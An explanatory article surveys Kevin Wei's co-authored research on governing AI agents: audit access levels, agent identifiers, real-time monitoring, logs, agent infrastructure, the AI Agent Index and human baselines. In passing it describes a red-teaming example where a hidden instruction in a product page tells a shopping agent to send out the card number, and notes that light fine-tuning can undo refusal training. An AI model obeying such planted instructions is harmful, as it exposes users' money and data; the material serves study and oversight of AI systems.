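# Kevin Wei's research on governing AI agents and evaluating AI models

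## Who Kevin Wei is and what their papers cover

Kevin Wei (he/they) works in AI governance, the study of how governments, companies and other institutions can steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Wei is a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation. Their papers, nearly all co-written, are mostly about AI agents and methods for testing AI models. AI agents are AI systems that plan and act towards a goal with little human supervision.

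The most recent account of Kevin Wei's career is GovAI's staff profile, *Kevin Wei*, dated 2026. It lists a law degree from Harvard, a master's in machine learning from the Georgia Institute of Technology, a past position as a visiting researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (the British government body that tests advanced AI models) and a current affiliation with the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative. Wei was a fellow at RAND, the American policy research organisation, from 2023 to 2025 and is still an adjunct technical analyst there. Earlier, Wei worked in the technology industry, as a senior program manager at a cloud company according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kevin Wei*, and researched Chinese AI policy in Beijing as a Schwarzman Scholar at Tsinghua University. Lawfare's *Kevin Wei* and Scholastica's *Kevin L. Wei, MS, MA (Graduate Student)* predate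 the law degree and describe Wei as a student.

Most of the papers date from Wei's time at RAND and Harvard, and they draw on law and political science about as often as on machine learning.

### An agent that buys shoes

When someone asks an AI agent to buy running shoes for under €100, the agent breaks the request into steps: it searches several shops, compares prices, puts a pair in a basket, fills in the delivery address and pays. The developer is the company that built the AI system. The deployer runs it and offers it to customers, for example through a shopping app. The user is the person who wants shoes, and the service providers are the shops and payment companies whose websites and software the agent uses. One company may be both developer and deployer, as when an AI lab offers an agent in its own app.

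Such an agent is usually built on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. This is called general-purpose AI because the same model that buys the shoes can also write code or summarise a contract. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Machado and colleagues, 2026) quotes a similar definition from the European Union's AI Act, which requires that a model show significant generality and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Generality makes oversight harder because nobody can test every use in advance.

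Developers and outside researchers can run model evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) uses a slightly broader definition that also covers whole AI systems. Its examples of methods include capability benchmarks and red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. To benchmark the shopping agent, an evaluator might build a mock shop, assign the agent two hundred purchases and count how many it gets right. To red-team it, an evaluator might hide an instruction in a product page that tells the agent to send the card number to a stranger.

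If the agent orders twelve pairs instead of one, the user sees a charge on her card. The shop sees an order from what looks like an ordinary browser and may have no way to tell that software placed it. The deployer probably has a log of the agent's steps, and the developer knows how the model did in testing and perhaps whether it had made this kind of mistake before. A regulator sees nothing until one of them reports the mistake.

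Enforcing any rule for AI agents requires information that companies hold. A legislature can easily ban unauthorised purchases, but an inspector needs the agent's log to apply the ban, and needs its test results as well to prevent the next case. Companies may not want to share either, because they have trade secrets to protect and sometimes want to avoid embarrassment.

### The main papers and their authors

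Each of Wei's main papers addresses part of that problem. The paper on visibility covers how outsiders could learn where, why, how and by whom agents are used. The paper on agent infrastructure describes shared systems around agents that could shape how they interact with the world. The AI Agent Index, which has two editions, records what developers publish about their agents. The paper on human baselines assesses how well evaluators measure people's performance on the tests they give to models. Another paper covers regulatory capture, a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. The most recent paper is about reports of incidents, both actual harms and near misses.

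| Subject | Year | Venue | Question | Method | Wei's place among the authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility into AI agents | 2024 | ACM FAccT conference | How can outsiders learn about the use of agents? | Design proposal | Co-author |
| Regulatory capture | 2024 | AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society | How do AI companies influence policy? | Interviews | First of four |
| AI Agent Index, first edition | 2025 | Public database and paper | What do developers disclose about their agents? | Review of published records | Co-author |
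| Agent infrastructure | 2025 | *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* | What systems outside agents could make them safer to deal with? | Design proposal | Second of eight |
| Human baselines | 2025 | International Conference on Machine Learning | How sound are comparisons between models and people? | Review of published evaluations | First of nine |
| AI Agent Index, second edition | 2026 | Public database and paper | What do developers disclose about their agents? | Review of published records | Co-author |
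| Incident reporting | 2026 | AAAI conference | How should reporting of harms from general-purpose AI work? | Industry case studies | First of two |

The first author in this field has usually done the largest share of the work, so it is reasonable to associate the papers on capture, baselines and incidents more closely with Wei than the other papers. But author order doesn't show who wrote each argument or whether every author fully agreed with it. Some papers do include such details. Schwab and colleagues, for example, list who drafted which numbered sections. Where a paper has no such list, its views are best attributed to its authors as a group.

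The order of names can also mislead readers about how much each author contributed. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists Wei third of four, but a note in the preprint credits the first three with equal contributions. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists Wei eighth of 21, and its equal-contribution note covers only the first two, Stephen Casper and Carson Ezell.

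Several people also worked on more than one of these papers. Ezell is a co-author of the regulatory capture paper, Alan Chan worked on the audit paper and led the one on agent infrastructure, and Chinmay Deshpande is an author of both the capture and the baselines papers. Agreement between two of these papers is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between papers by unrelated researchers.

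### China, local officials and auditors

Three other publications fall outside the main groups. In a RAND report of December 2024, Oliver Guest and Wei compared how the United States and China govern general-purpose AI. The summary in *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Governance Gap*, from IAPS (the research institute where Guest worked), lists three areas where the countries diverged: the focus of domestic regulation, the principles behind it, and their approach to international governance. Guest and Wei thought the two countries might still need to cooperate on global safety and security risks, and that understanding the differences could help.

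Guest and Wei's comparison is now dated. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, has since argued that the two strategies are converging under President Trump, with both governments pushing domestic adoption of AI, supporting exports and open-source models, and trying to manage risks without holding back development. The convergence is partial. The US government still talks about dominance and the Chinese government about multilateralism, so the third divergence Guest and Wei identified remains, at least in rhetoric. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* noted in June 2026 that the two governments' only round of official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, had produced no meaningful progress. It added that critics of further talks expect the Chinese government to use them as cover to object to export controls.

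Hatz and colleagues surveyed American local elected officials, who would have to make any local rules on AI. They asked the same questions in two waves, in April and May 2022 and in May and June 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. CivicPulse, a non-profit that surveys officials, drew random samples from its list of officials serving places with more than 1,000 residents. The two waves received 524 and 504 complete responses.

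Officials' support for government regulation of AI rose significantly between the two survey waves. It grew in both parties, but much more among Republicans, a majority of whom came to favour it. Many officials felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI. Most expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation over the coming decades. Officials supported most of the proposed policies, but not a universal basic income.

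A survey of this design can detect a change in opinion but cannot establish that ChatGPT caused it, and the authors say they cannot rule out other influences. Each wave also had its own sample, so part of the change could come from differences in who answered. Party is unlikely to explain the change, because Republicans, who favour regulation less, rose from 55% of the first sample to 59% of the second, which should have lowered support.

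These answers are now more than three years old, and local governments have since started using the technology themselves. Tech Policy Press' *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did* covers a smaller group, not a national sample. Two-thirds of that group used generative AI for work at least monthly, and most had no policy on it.

The audit paper is the most directly relevant to the information that companies hold. Casper and colleagues examined what access outside auditors need to assess an AI system meaningfully. In January 2024, the field had no widely adopted norms for such audits. In the publicly known external audits of leading systems, auditors could send inputs and read outputs, but had little other information beyond a "model card", a short summary document. Yet regulation already relied on testing. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President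 Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers of certain models to share test results with the federal government.

The authors separate four levels or kinds of access:

- Black-box access lets the auditor write inputs and read the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities from which a language model picks its next word.
- White-box access opens the whole system: the weights (the numbers that training sets), the activations (the values inside the model as it handles an input) and the gradients, which tell an auditor how small changes would alter the result. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further.
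- Outside-the-box access covers the surroundings, such as code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

Their first argument against relying on black-box audits is that an auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. A black-box test can therefore prove that a fault exists but, without further assumptions, can never rule one out. They give the example of an auditor checking whether a model panders to users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can collect conversations and look for pandering. With white-box access, the auditor can train a classifier, a small program that sorts cases into groups, to predict from the model's internal activations whether the user has come across as conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably does not represent the difference and so can hardly act on it. This is better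 evidence than a collection of harmless conversations, though a weak classifier would fail too.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but several studies had found that a little fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples could almost entirely undo this. An auditor who can only prompt a model may never discover that it still has the dangerous ability. Outside-the-box access lets auditors see what the developer has already tested, so they can test what was missed.

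The paper is a review and an argument, and it doesn't include an experiment comparing what two teams of auditors find when given different access to the same system. Its evidence on attacks is most convincing for image models, where gradients show directly which pixels to change. This method is harder to apply to text because words are discrete, and the paper acknowledges that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive. It also calls the tools for reading a model's internals imperfect. But it makes a good point that several of the most effective black-box attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who first built them with white-box access to an open model.

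Deeper access for auditors could leak trade secrets or the model itself. To reduce this risk, Casper and colleagues propose keeping the weights on the developer's servers. Auditors could run their tests through a special interface or work on site in a secure room, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities. They would also have confidentiality duties like those of financial auditors. The researchers admit that nobody yet knew how to build an interface that was at once flexible, comprehensive and secure. When Google lobbied the EU on the draft AI Act in 2021, it maintained that there would always be better methods than direct access to source code. The researchers call this claim unsubstantiated.

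Later work has mostly added to this position. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit should have at least black-box access, because it carries less risk than deeper access, works on any kind of model and captures how the system would behave in practice. This is compatible with the claim that black-box access is not enough, but it leaves open when an audit needs more. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026) goes beyond access to consider authority, since people can contribute to an evaluation without any say over its priorities, its methods or whether anyone publishes the results. If an auditor had all the weights of the shopping agent's model but a contract forbade publication, the shop, the user and the regulator would know no more than before.

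## Proposals for overseeing AI agents

An audit examines an AI system at one point in time. Once customers have an agent, they connect it to new tools, give it goals that nobody tested and sometimes let it start other agents. Wei co-wrote two papers about this later stage, *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025).

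Both papers are conceptual. They include no trials or cost measurements, so they can show that a measure makes sense but not that it works. The 2024 paper presents a range of options and calls for more research into their drawbacks before they are implemented.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

The 2024 paper concentrates on deployers, because they can already see everything that goes into an agent and comes out of it.

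An agent identifier is a mark that shows others they are dealing with an AI agent. Its designer has to decide which outputs carry it. An image could have a watermark, and a request to a website could have a header, a short line of text sent with the request. Chan and colleagues suggest that a purchase of any size may warrant an identifier, but a request for computing power perhaps only above a certain amount. The designer also has to decide who can read the identifier. For a bank transfer, that could be the bank, the recipient or both. The designer can also make the identifier point to a particular agent, which helps far more in an investigation but may require cryptography to prove where the agent came from.

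The deployer can attach an agent card, a file with more information about the agent. It might list the underlying model's test results and past incidents, the agent's goal, tools and permissions, whether a person or another agent started it, and the companies and people behind it. If a regulator hears that an agent is running financial scams, it could match the identifier on the transactions to a card, find the deployer and ask it to investigate or shut the agent down. A more detailed card is more useful but more intrusive, so the authors would match the level of detail to the risk.

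In real-time monitoring, software checks an agent's actions as they happen and flags or blocks the bad ones. Because the checks must be immediate, this method suits clear rules, such as a list of permitted tools, a usage cap or a ban on sending out confidential data. In a GovAI blog post also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan gives the example of flagging financial transactions above a certain sum for the user to review. Software can also monitor several agents together, since many agents' prices moving in step may be a sign of collusion even if each price increase is ordinary on its own.

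Monitoring can be done without storing logs. Chan and colleagues compare it to a messaging app's filter, which can delete an abusive message without keeping anyone's chat history. This matters to business customers with secrets to protect. Some cloud companies already monitored such customers' use of language models for abuse while promising not to log it.

Activity logs are records of an agent's inputs and outputs, kept for later examination. They are most useful when harm builds up slowly. Suppose a company gives an agent the ongoing job of finding, interviewing and hiring staff. If the agent is biased against some applicants, no single rejection will prove it, and the pattern may emerge only after years or across many companies. By then the original agent may have stopped running, and the company may have started another with the same instructions and memory. Logs therefore have to outlast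 the agent, and investigators may have to combine the logs of successive agents.

### Surveillance and agents without a deployer

If agents do much of what people now do for themselves, a record of an agent's activity is close to a record of its user's life. The authors raise this objection themselves. Governments or deployers could abuse the data, and might find agents easier to watch than people because everything an agent does passes through its deployer. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, compares this with web tracking. Tracking may show that someone visited several airline sites, while an agent's instructions could show that she has a medical condition, can't spend more than a certain amount and is flying to a job interview without her employer's knowledge.

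Chan and colleagues reply that access to the data can vary in detail and quantity. One party might see only totals, another individual records without names, and a third records that identify people. A party might also get every record, only those that match an approved search, or only a few specific records it has shown a compelling reason to see. Each party should get the least access it needs for a legitimate purpose. Finance offers a precedent, as the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects identifying information on traders only above a set threshold.

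Graded access limits who may read the data, but it doesn't protect against theft or against a government that loosens the rules after the data has been collected. Collecting less data protects against both, and the paper recommends this too. But slow harms require keeping data for a long time, which conflicts with collecting less, and the paper gives no rule for choosing between the two.

A user can also download an open model and run an agent without any deployer. For such cases, the authors consider oversight by compute providers, the companies that supply computing power. A large deployment needs a lot of computing power, which businesses usually rent in the cloud, so a provider could notice the deployment and ask for proof that the customer uses identifiers or logs. The authors acknowledge that a handful of providers dominate the market, so monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring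 much of society, and that a provider with lax security could leak what it learned. Cloud providers would also miss small deployments, such as one shopper's agent running on a laptop.

Shops and banks could partly close that gap by refusing agents without identifiers, but an agent can get around the refusal by clicking through the website as a person would. And if many services accept only agents from approved deployers, users may get stuck with agents that serve them badly or spy on them. The authors suggest starting with voluntary standards and free tools, on the model of Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites. Courts could also consider compliance when deciding whether a user is liable for her agent's actions.

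Locally run agents are still a problem. In August 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned in *Back to the Future* that people were running such agents under their own user accounts, which lets an agent impersonate its user and access almost anything the user can.

### Infrastructure around the agent

The 2025 paper goes beyond information about agents to the systems around them. Chan and colleagues compare training a model to behave well to driver training, and agent infrastructure to the traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras that make the road safer whoever is driving. Training and infrastructure complement each other. The analogy is weaker on who builds the infrastructure, because a city can install a traffic light and fine drivers who ignore it, but no authority has that power over the whole internet.

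The authors sort the infrastructure by function. The first function is attribution, which means connecting actions and other information to particular agents, users or companies. Identity binding authenticates a person or company and links that identity to an agent or its actions, much as a number plate links a car to a driver. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and release it only when, for example, someone takes legal action. An agent ID identifies one running copy of an agent and can contain its certificates and other details. It could also link an agent to the sub-agents it creates, which the login tokens of individual websites cannot do.

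Certification lets someone vouch for facts about an agent, such as which tools it can use, how it handles sensitive data or how much it may do without human approval. Others need to be able to check the certificate, and someone has to be able to revoke it. The obvious danger is that a certificate may be worthless. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe (now TrustArc), which sold privacy seals to websites and claimed to verify their privacy policies, but often made no checks at all. Benjamin Edelman found in 2009 that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. This is an example of adverse selection, because a site that has earned little trust has more reason to buy a seal. Chan and colleagues propose overseeing certifiers and making their methods transparent. That would help, but someone would then have to check the overseers, and some claims, such as a promise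 that an agent will never break a safety rule, may be impossible to verify with current science.

Interaction infrastructure shapes what happens while an agent deals with others:

- An agent channel separates agents' traffic from other traffic to a service, for instance through a dedicated software interface. If a malicious message spreads from agent to agent, the service can close that channel and stay open to people.
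- An oversight layer detects when an agent needs outside intervention and gives a person, or another trusted system, a way to step in. People tend to ignore warnings that come too often. NIST now warns of "consent fatigue", in which users click "allow" just to keep the work moving.
- Inter-agent communication covers the rules and systems by which agents exchange messages, for example to warn each other of a security flaw. Spam and malicious code could use the same route.
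- A commitment device enforces a promise between agents. In escrow, for example, a third party holds the money until both sides have done their part. Software can enforce some promises automatically, but it can't tell whether a builder has finished a house unless it has a reliable source of information about the house.

Agent channels would need to attract agents, perhaps with simpler interfaces or higher usage limits. In 2025 the authors thought there might be little time to do this, because agents could soon handle ordinary websites well enough not to need separate channels.

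Response infrastructure deals with harm once it has begun. It includes incident reporting systems, the subject of a later paper by Wei and Lennart Heim, and rollbacks, which void or undo an agent's actions. Banks already reverse fraudulent payments, and the authors would extend this to more kinds of action. They concede that rollbacks cannot undo a physical injury, and that merchants may resist them because cancelled orders make demand harder to predict.

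Easy rollbacks also create moral hazard, which means that people take less care when somebody else bears the cost. Because whoever ran the rollbacks would pay for mistakes, developers would have less reason to build good oversight layers and users would have less reason to watch their agents. The authors suggest addressing this through insurance terms, under which a user might pay a premium for access to rollbacks or cover part of each loss. That would give users a reason to be careful, but it would put pressure on developers only if insurers charged more for unreliable agents.

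The most general objection is that many of these proposals are useless until others adopt them. Two agents can't communicate without a shared protocol, and an ID doesn't help a shop whose software can't read it. Each new participant makes such a system more valuable to the rest, and this network effect gives large companies with existing partners an advantage over small ones with better designs. A dominant company might also deliberately keep its system incompatible with its rivals'. But oversight layers and rollbacks are useful even if few others have them.

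A widely adopted protocol can be hard to replace even when it has a known flaw, as the Border Gateway Protocol shows. Networks use it to exchange routes for internet traffic, but it gives them no way to verify those routes. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within Pakistan and accidentally took it down worldwide. Networks have still been slow to adopt a verifiable version.

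### Following one wrong order

Suppose the user from the earlier example asks for one pair of shoes under €100, and her agent orders twelve pairs at €90 each. The table shows how both papers' measures would apply to the €1,080 order if everyone had adopted them.

| Measure | What it reveals | Who can act | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time monitoring or an oversight layer | An unusually large order, before payment | Deployer and user | The user rejects it, so there is nothing to undo |
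| Agent identifier and card | That an agent is buying, and perhaps its spending limit | Shop | The shop asks for confirmation or refuses |
| Certificate | Whether an auditor vouched for the agent's purchase checks | Shop | The shop can turn away uncertified agents |
| Agent channel | Whether other agents are placing similar orders | Shop | The shop pauses orders from agents but still serves people |
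| Activity log | The step at which one pair became twelve | Deployer or investigator | None directly, but it helps to settle who was at fault |
| Identity binding | Which person or company answers for the agent | Shop or payment company, if necessary through an intermediary | They know whom to contact or pursue |
| Rollback | Nothing new | Shop or payment company | They cancel the order and refund the money |
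| Incident report | That the fault may affect other users | Developer or regulator | None, but it may prevent the next one |

The early measures are the cheapest, since rejecting an order costs nothing, while a refund after delivery still leaves someone paying to ship eleven pairs back. Monitoring catches this order only because it is so large. If the agent had bought a single €90 pair in the wrong size, it would not have broken any spending rule, and the user would probably have been the first to notice.

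The log matters most if the parties disagree. It could show that the user typed "12" by mistake, that the model misread her request, or that the shop's page contained a hidden instruction to buy more. Each suggests a different party is at fault, but neither paper says who should pay. Chan and colleagues state that identity binding does not settle liability. In December 2026, Flanagan was still asking who is responsible when an agent buys something its user told it not to buy.

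### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

Identifiers are already in use. With Web Bot Auth, a protocol for automated visitors to websites, the operator signs each request with a secret cryptographic key. As Rijo explains in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026), the operator publishes a matching public key on its own web domain, so the website can check which service sent the request. The specification, *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026) from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, was still a draft in September. According to *web-bot-auth*, an explainer on a personal website, OpenAI already signs the requests of its browsing agent Operator, and the web-infrastructure companies Cloudflare and Vercel, as well as Amazon's cloud business, can verify such signatures.

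A signature like this would tell the shoe shop which company's agent had placed the order, but not for which customer. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the same gap, in which servers deal with an intermediary and can't identify the user behind it. One response is a Hashed User ID, a code that stands for a user's account. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reports that this code lets a website act on one account behind a shared agent without treating all the agent's users alike. But if every shop received the same code for the same person, they could combine their records of her. Flanagan warns about this kind of linking, and notes that proof of an agent's authority doesn't always require the name of the person who granted it.

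Constantin (2026) reports in *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* that Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google and Microsoft are developing PACT, a protocol to verify legitimate web traffic without tracking users.

In *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), who work at Cloudflare and Amazon, drafted a file similar to the agent card. The file lists a signing service's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys, which helps websites manage traffic. The card in the 2024 paper would give regulators much more information, including the agent's permissions and past incidents.

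Large companies have backed communication protocols from the start. Anthropic published its Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, in 2024. Google introduced A2A, for messages between agents, with several large enterprises as partners, and Chan and colleagues cite this as an example of using existing networks to win adoption. For oversight, Jadhav (2026), in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, describes a platform that combines controls on running agents with optional hardware monitoring. Several standards bodies are also at work, and Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less direct duplication between two of the main ones than one might expect.

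Governments have mostly not moved beyond consultation. NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 (National Law Review, *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). Earlier that month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) had proposed a NIST project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). NIST has since endorsed the core idea of identity binding, that agents should have their own identifiers tied to the user or system that operates them. It considers this harder for consumers' agents than for companies' own, and describes work on credentials for consumers' agents as still at an early stage.

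The US government has no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of its own AI agents, according to Doug Cossa, an official quoted in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to make sure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. Chan and colleagues suggest that identifiers could help companies comply. But the rule protects people who deal with AI directly, so it may not help a shop whose server accepted the order for twelve pairs without any person involved.

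## Reviews of what developers and evaluators publish

Agent cards and identifiers would give outsiders more information about agents. The AI Agent Index records how much developers already publish. A review of published information can't establish what a company does in private.

### The first AI Agent Index

Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) compiled the first edition of *The AI Agent Index*. Between August 2024 and January 2025, they looked for agents through web searches, academic papers, benchmark leaderboards and existing lists. To qualify, a system had to be able to reach a goal without exact instructions, affect the world with little human involvement, act as though pursuing an objective, and plan over many steps. They left out standalone language models, most toolkits for building agents, and anything not meaningfully more agentic than the ChatGPT of the time.

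Wei and his coauthors listed 67 systems as of 31 December 2024 and filled in 33 fields about each. They also sent drafts to the developers, 36% of whom replied. They found that developers had released documentation for 47 of the systems and code for 33. They found a public safety policy for only 13 systems, external safety evaluations for six and internal ones for five.

### Thirty agents in the 2025 edition

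Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, covered fewer agents in more depth. Leon Staufer led the project, and Wei was among those who annotated the agents. The team used AI research tools to find 95 candidates, compared the list with other databases and consulted two experts on Chinese AI. An agent had to meet three sets of criteria:

- Agency. The agent had to work with little oversight, pursue complex goals, act through tools and handle loosely specified tasks of different kinds. In practice it had to make at least three tool calls on its own and be able to change things on a computer, not just read them.
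- Impact. One of three signs was enough: at least 10,000 online searches or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer on one of several lists of leading AI companies.
- Practicality. The agent had to be open to the public, usable without software engineering skills and suitable for general tasks.

Of the 30 agents that passed, 12 were chat applications with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, and five were browser agents, such as Perplexity's Comet. The other 13 were enterprise platforms, which businesses use to set up agents for their own work.

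For each of the 30 agents, the team filled in 45 fields, 1,350 in all, on the product, the company, the technical design, user control, interaction with websites and other software, and safety. Each annotator took certain fields across all the agents, which helped keep the standard consistent. A second person reviewed every entry, and the annotators settled 37 discrepancies by discussion. They then had GPT-5.2 look for errors and checked its suggestions by hand.

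Companies had four weeks from 12 December 2025 to correct the draft. Only 23% responded, and four of the 30 entries received substantive comments. The team ran no experiments on the agents, so the entries describe documented behaviour.

The authors described autonomy on a five-level scale based on the user's role. At level 1, the user directs the work and the agent helps on demand. At level 2, they plan and work together, and at level 3, the agent takes the lead but consults the user. At level 4, the user only gives approval or helps when the agent is stuck, and at level 5, the user can only watch.

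| Type of agent | Number | Typical autonomy | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications | 12 | Levels 1–3 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | Levels 4–5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise platforms | 13 | Levels 1–2 during design, often 3–5 once running | 69 of 104 (66%) |

Many products span several levels. Claude Code, for instance, ranges from level 1 to 4 depending on its settings. The difference matters when an agent shops for a user. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before checkout, while Comet, according to Staufer and colleagues, continues on its own once it has started.

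*Further Details*, on the AI Agent Index's website, counts 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy". Developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of them: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Evaluating the underlying model is not a substitute, because a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may behave differently once it has a browser, a memory and a stored credit card. Staufer said in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by concentrating on the underlying model.

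Developers publish a lot about their agents, but not much about safety. Of all 30 agents, 25 had no published internal safety results and 23 had no information on third-party testing. Developers had reported capability benchmarks for nine. Of the 240 safety fields, 135 were empty. The whole Index had 227 gaps, so if both counts define a gap the same way, only about 8% of the other fields were empty.

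Staufer and colleagues call this a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish broad safety frameworks but little of the evidence needed to judge risk. The developers of half the agents had published such a framework. The pattern is real, but the label implies a motive that public documents can't confirm or rule out.

Another explanation is that nobody controls the whole agent. Almost all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and many developers did not build the model their agent uses. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, uses OpenAI's models and lets business customers configure their own agents. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and its customers cannot inspect the model. Even so, HubSpot could publish more. It had an outside firm try to break into the product, but the authors could not find the firm's method or results published anywhere.

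Online shops also had little information for telling whether a visitor was an AI agent. For 21 of the agents, the review found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI, and six imitated ordinary browser traffic. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because its Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent.

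### What an empty field means

The annotators wrote "None found" if they found no public information, and "None" only if they had confirmed that something did not exist. A developer may have tested its agent thoroughly but kept the results private because they would help attackers or competitors. Or it may have shared them only with customers under contract. Some companies withhold information to influence policy, a subject of Wei's interviews on regulatory capture.

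The authors may also have missed documents, particularly in languages other than English and Mandarin. They found a published safety framework for only one of the five agents from Chinese companies, and caution that the others may not have documented their practices publicly. The companies had a chance to reply, which makes such oversights less likely, but so few gave substantive replies that this was a weak check.

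A filled field also doesn't prove good safety work. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, but its entries on the risks evaluated and on internal results both refer to the same section on agentic misuse in the system card for Opus 4.5, a model that can power it. Whether that section evaluates the agent is a matter of judgement, and the paper is inconsistent about it. It lists four agents with their own system cards in its findings, but only two in its case study of ChatGPT Agent, which leaves out Claude Code. In the first edition, Casper and colleagues gave no scores, partly because they worried that developers might game an index with perfunctory disclosures.

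Because of these gaps, a customer, shop or regulator who relies on public documents cannot check whether or how most of these agents were tested. This supports the authors' view that voluntary reporting has been insufficient. It doesn't show that the agents are unsafe, or that a legal duty to disclose would do more than add paperwork.

In the first edition, 13 of 67 systems (19%) had a public safety policy, and in the second, 15 of 30 (50%) had a published safety framework. But the second edition included only prominent general-purpose products, while the first included 18 academic projects and many specialised tools. Large companies are more likely to have a formal policy, so the share could have risen even if no developer had changed anything.

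The questions also changed. Only nine fields stayed the same, while 16 were revised and 16 were new. Even the lower response rate may not mean that developers became less open, since academic groups had often replied to the first edition. Measuring a trend would require asking the same questions about comparable agents each year, and the 2025 edition could be the starting point. It covers only what developers had published by 31 December 2025.

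### What a human baseline needs to report

Suppose a developer publishes a result showing that a shopping agent got 170 of 200 test purchases right. The agent is worse than ordinary shoppers if they get 195 right, and better if they get 150. A human baseline provides this comparison, but it is only useful if the reader knows who the shoppers were and under what conditions they worked.

The 2025 paper on human baselines argues that they need to be more rigorous and transparent. It draws on measurement theory (the study of how well a test captures what it is meant to measure) and offers recommendations and a reporting checklist. The explanation below is based on other works, not on the full text of that paper.

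McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. They developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. It applies to model reports, the documents that developers publish about new models, and it assesses how clearly they describe a test, not how good the test is. If the evaluators used a human baseline, STREAM asks:

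- Who took part, and how did the evaluators recruit them?
- How well did people do, and how did their test differ from the model's?
- How did the evaluators elicit people's performance?

The last question matters because effort and resources affect scores. The same chemist will probably do better with two hours, a library and a bonus for correct answers than with ten unpaid minutes and no books. Under STREAM, developers without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another point of comparison.

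McCaslin and colleagues also describe a checklist that Wei co-wrote at RAND for rigorous capability evaluations. Its reporting measures include registering the planned analysis in advance, specifying the prompting techniques and computing budget, and giving baseline scores.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked the spring 2025 model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were satisfied in part or in full by at least one report. No report satisfied any of the other seven, which include giving an example question and fully describing how the testers drew out the model's abilities.

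The Gemini report compared the new model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see progress but not how the model compared with people. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

But the added baseline has its own problem, which the researchers acknowledge. One of the six tests was a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for help with problems in laboratory protocols. The experts had taken a harder version, in which they had to select every correct answer, while Gemini had to pick only one. The format can matter a lot. In the o3 report, which used the easier format, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio, which created the test, gave them the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A reader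 of the o3 report alone would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

The researchers reviewed only three reports and deliberately chose companies whose reports were relatively detailed, so the industry as a whole was probably less open. They had also helped write the standard they applied. To limit bias, two of them usually assessed each test separately before all three researchers discussed it, and they invited the companies' safety teams to object. They still expect reasonable people to disagree with some of their ratings.

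### When the test is a task

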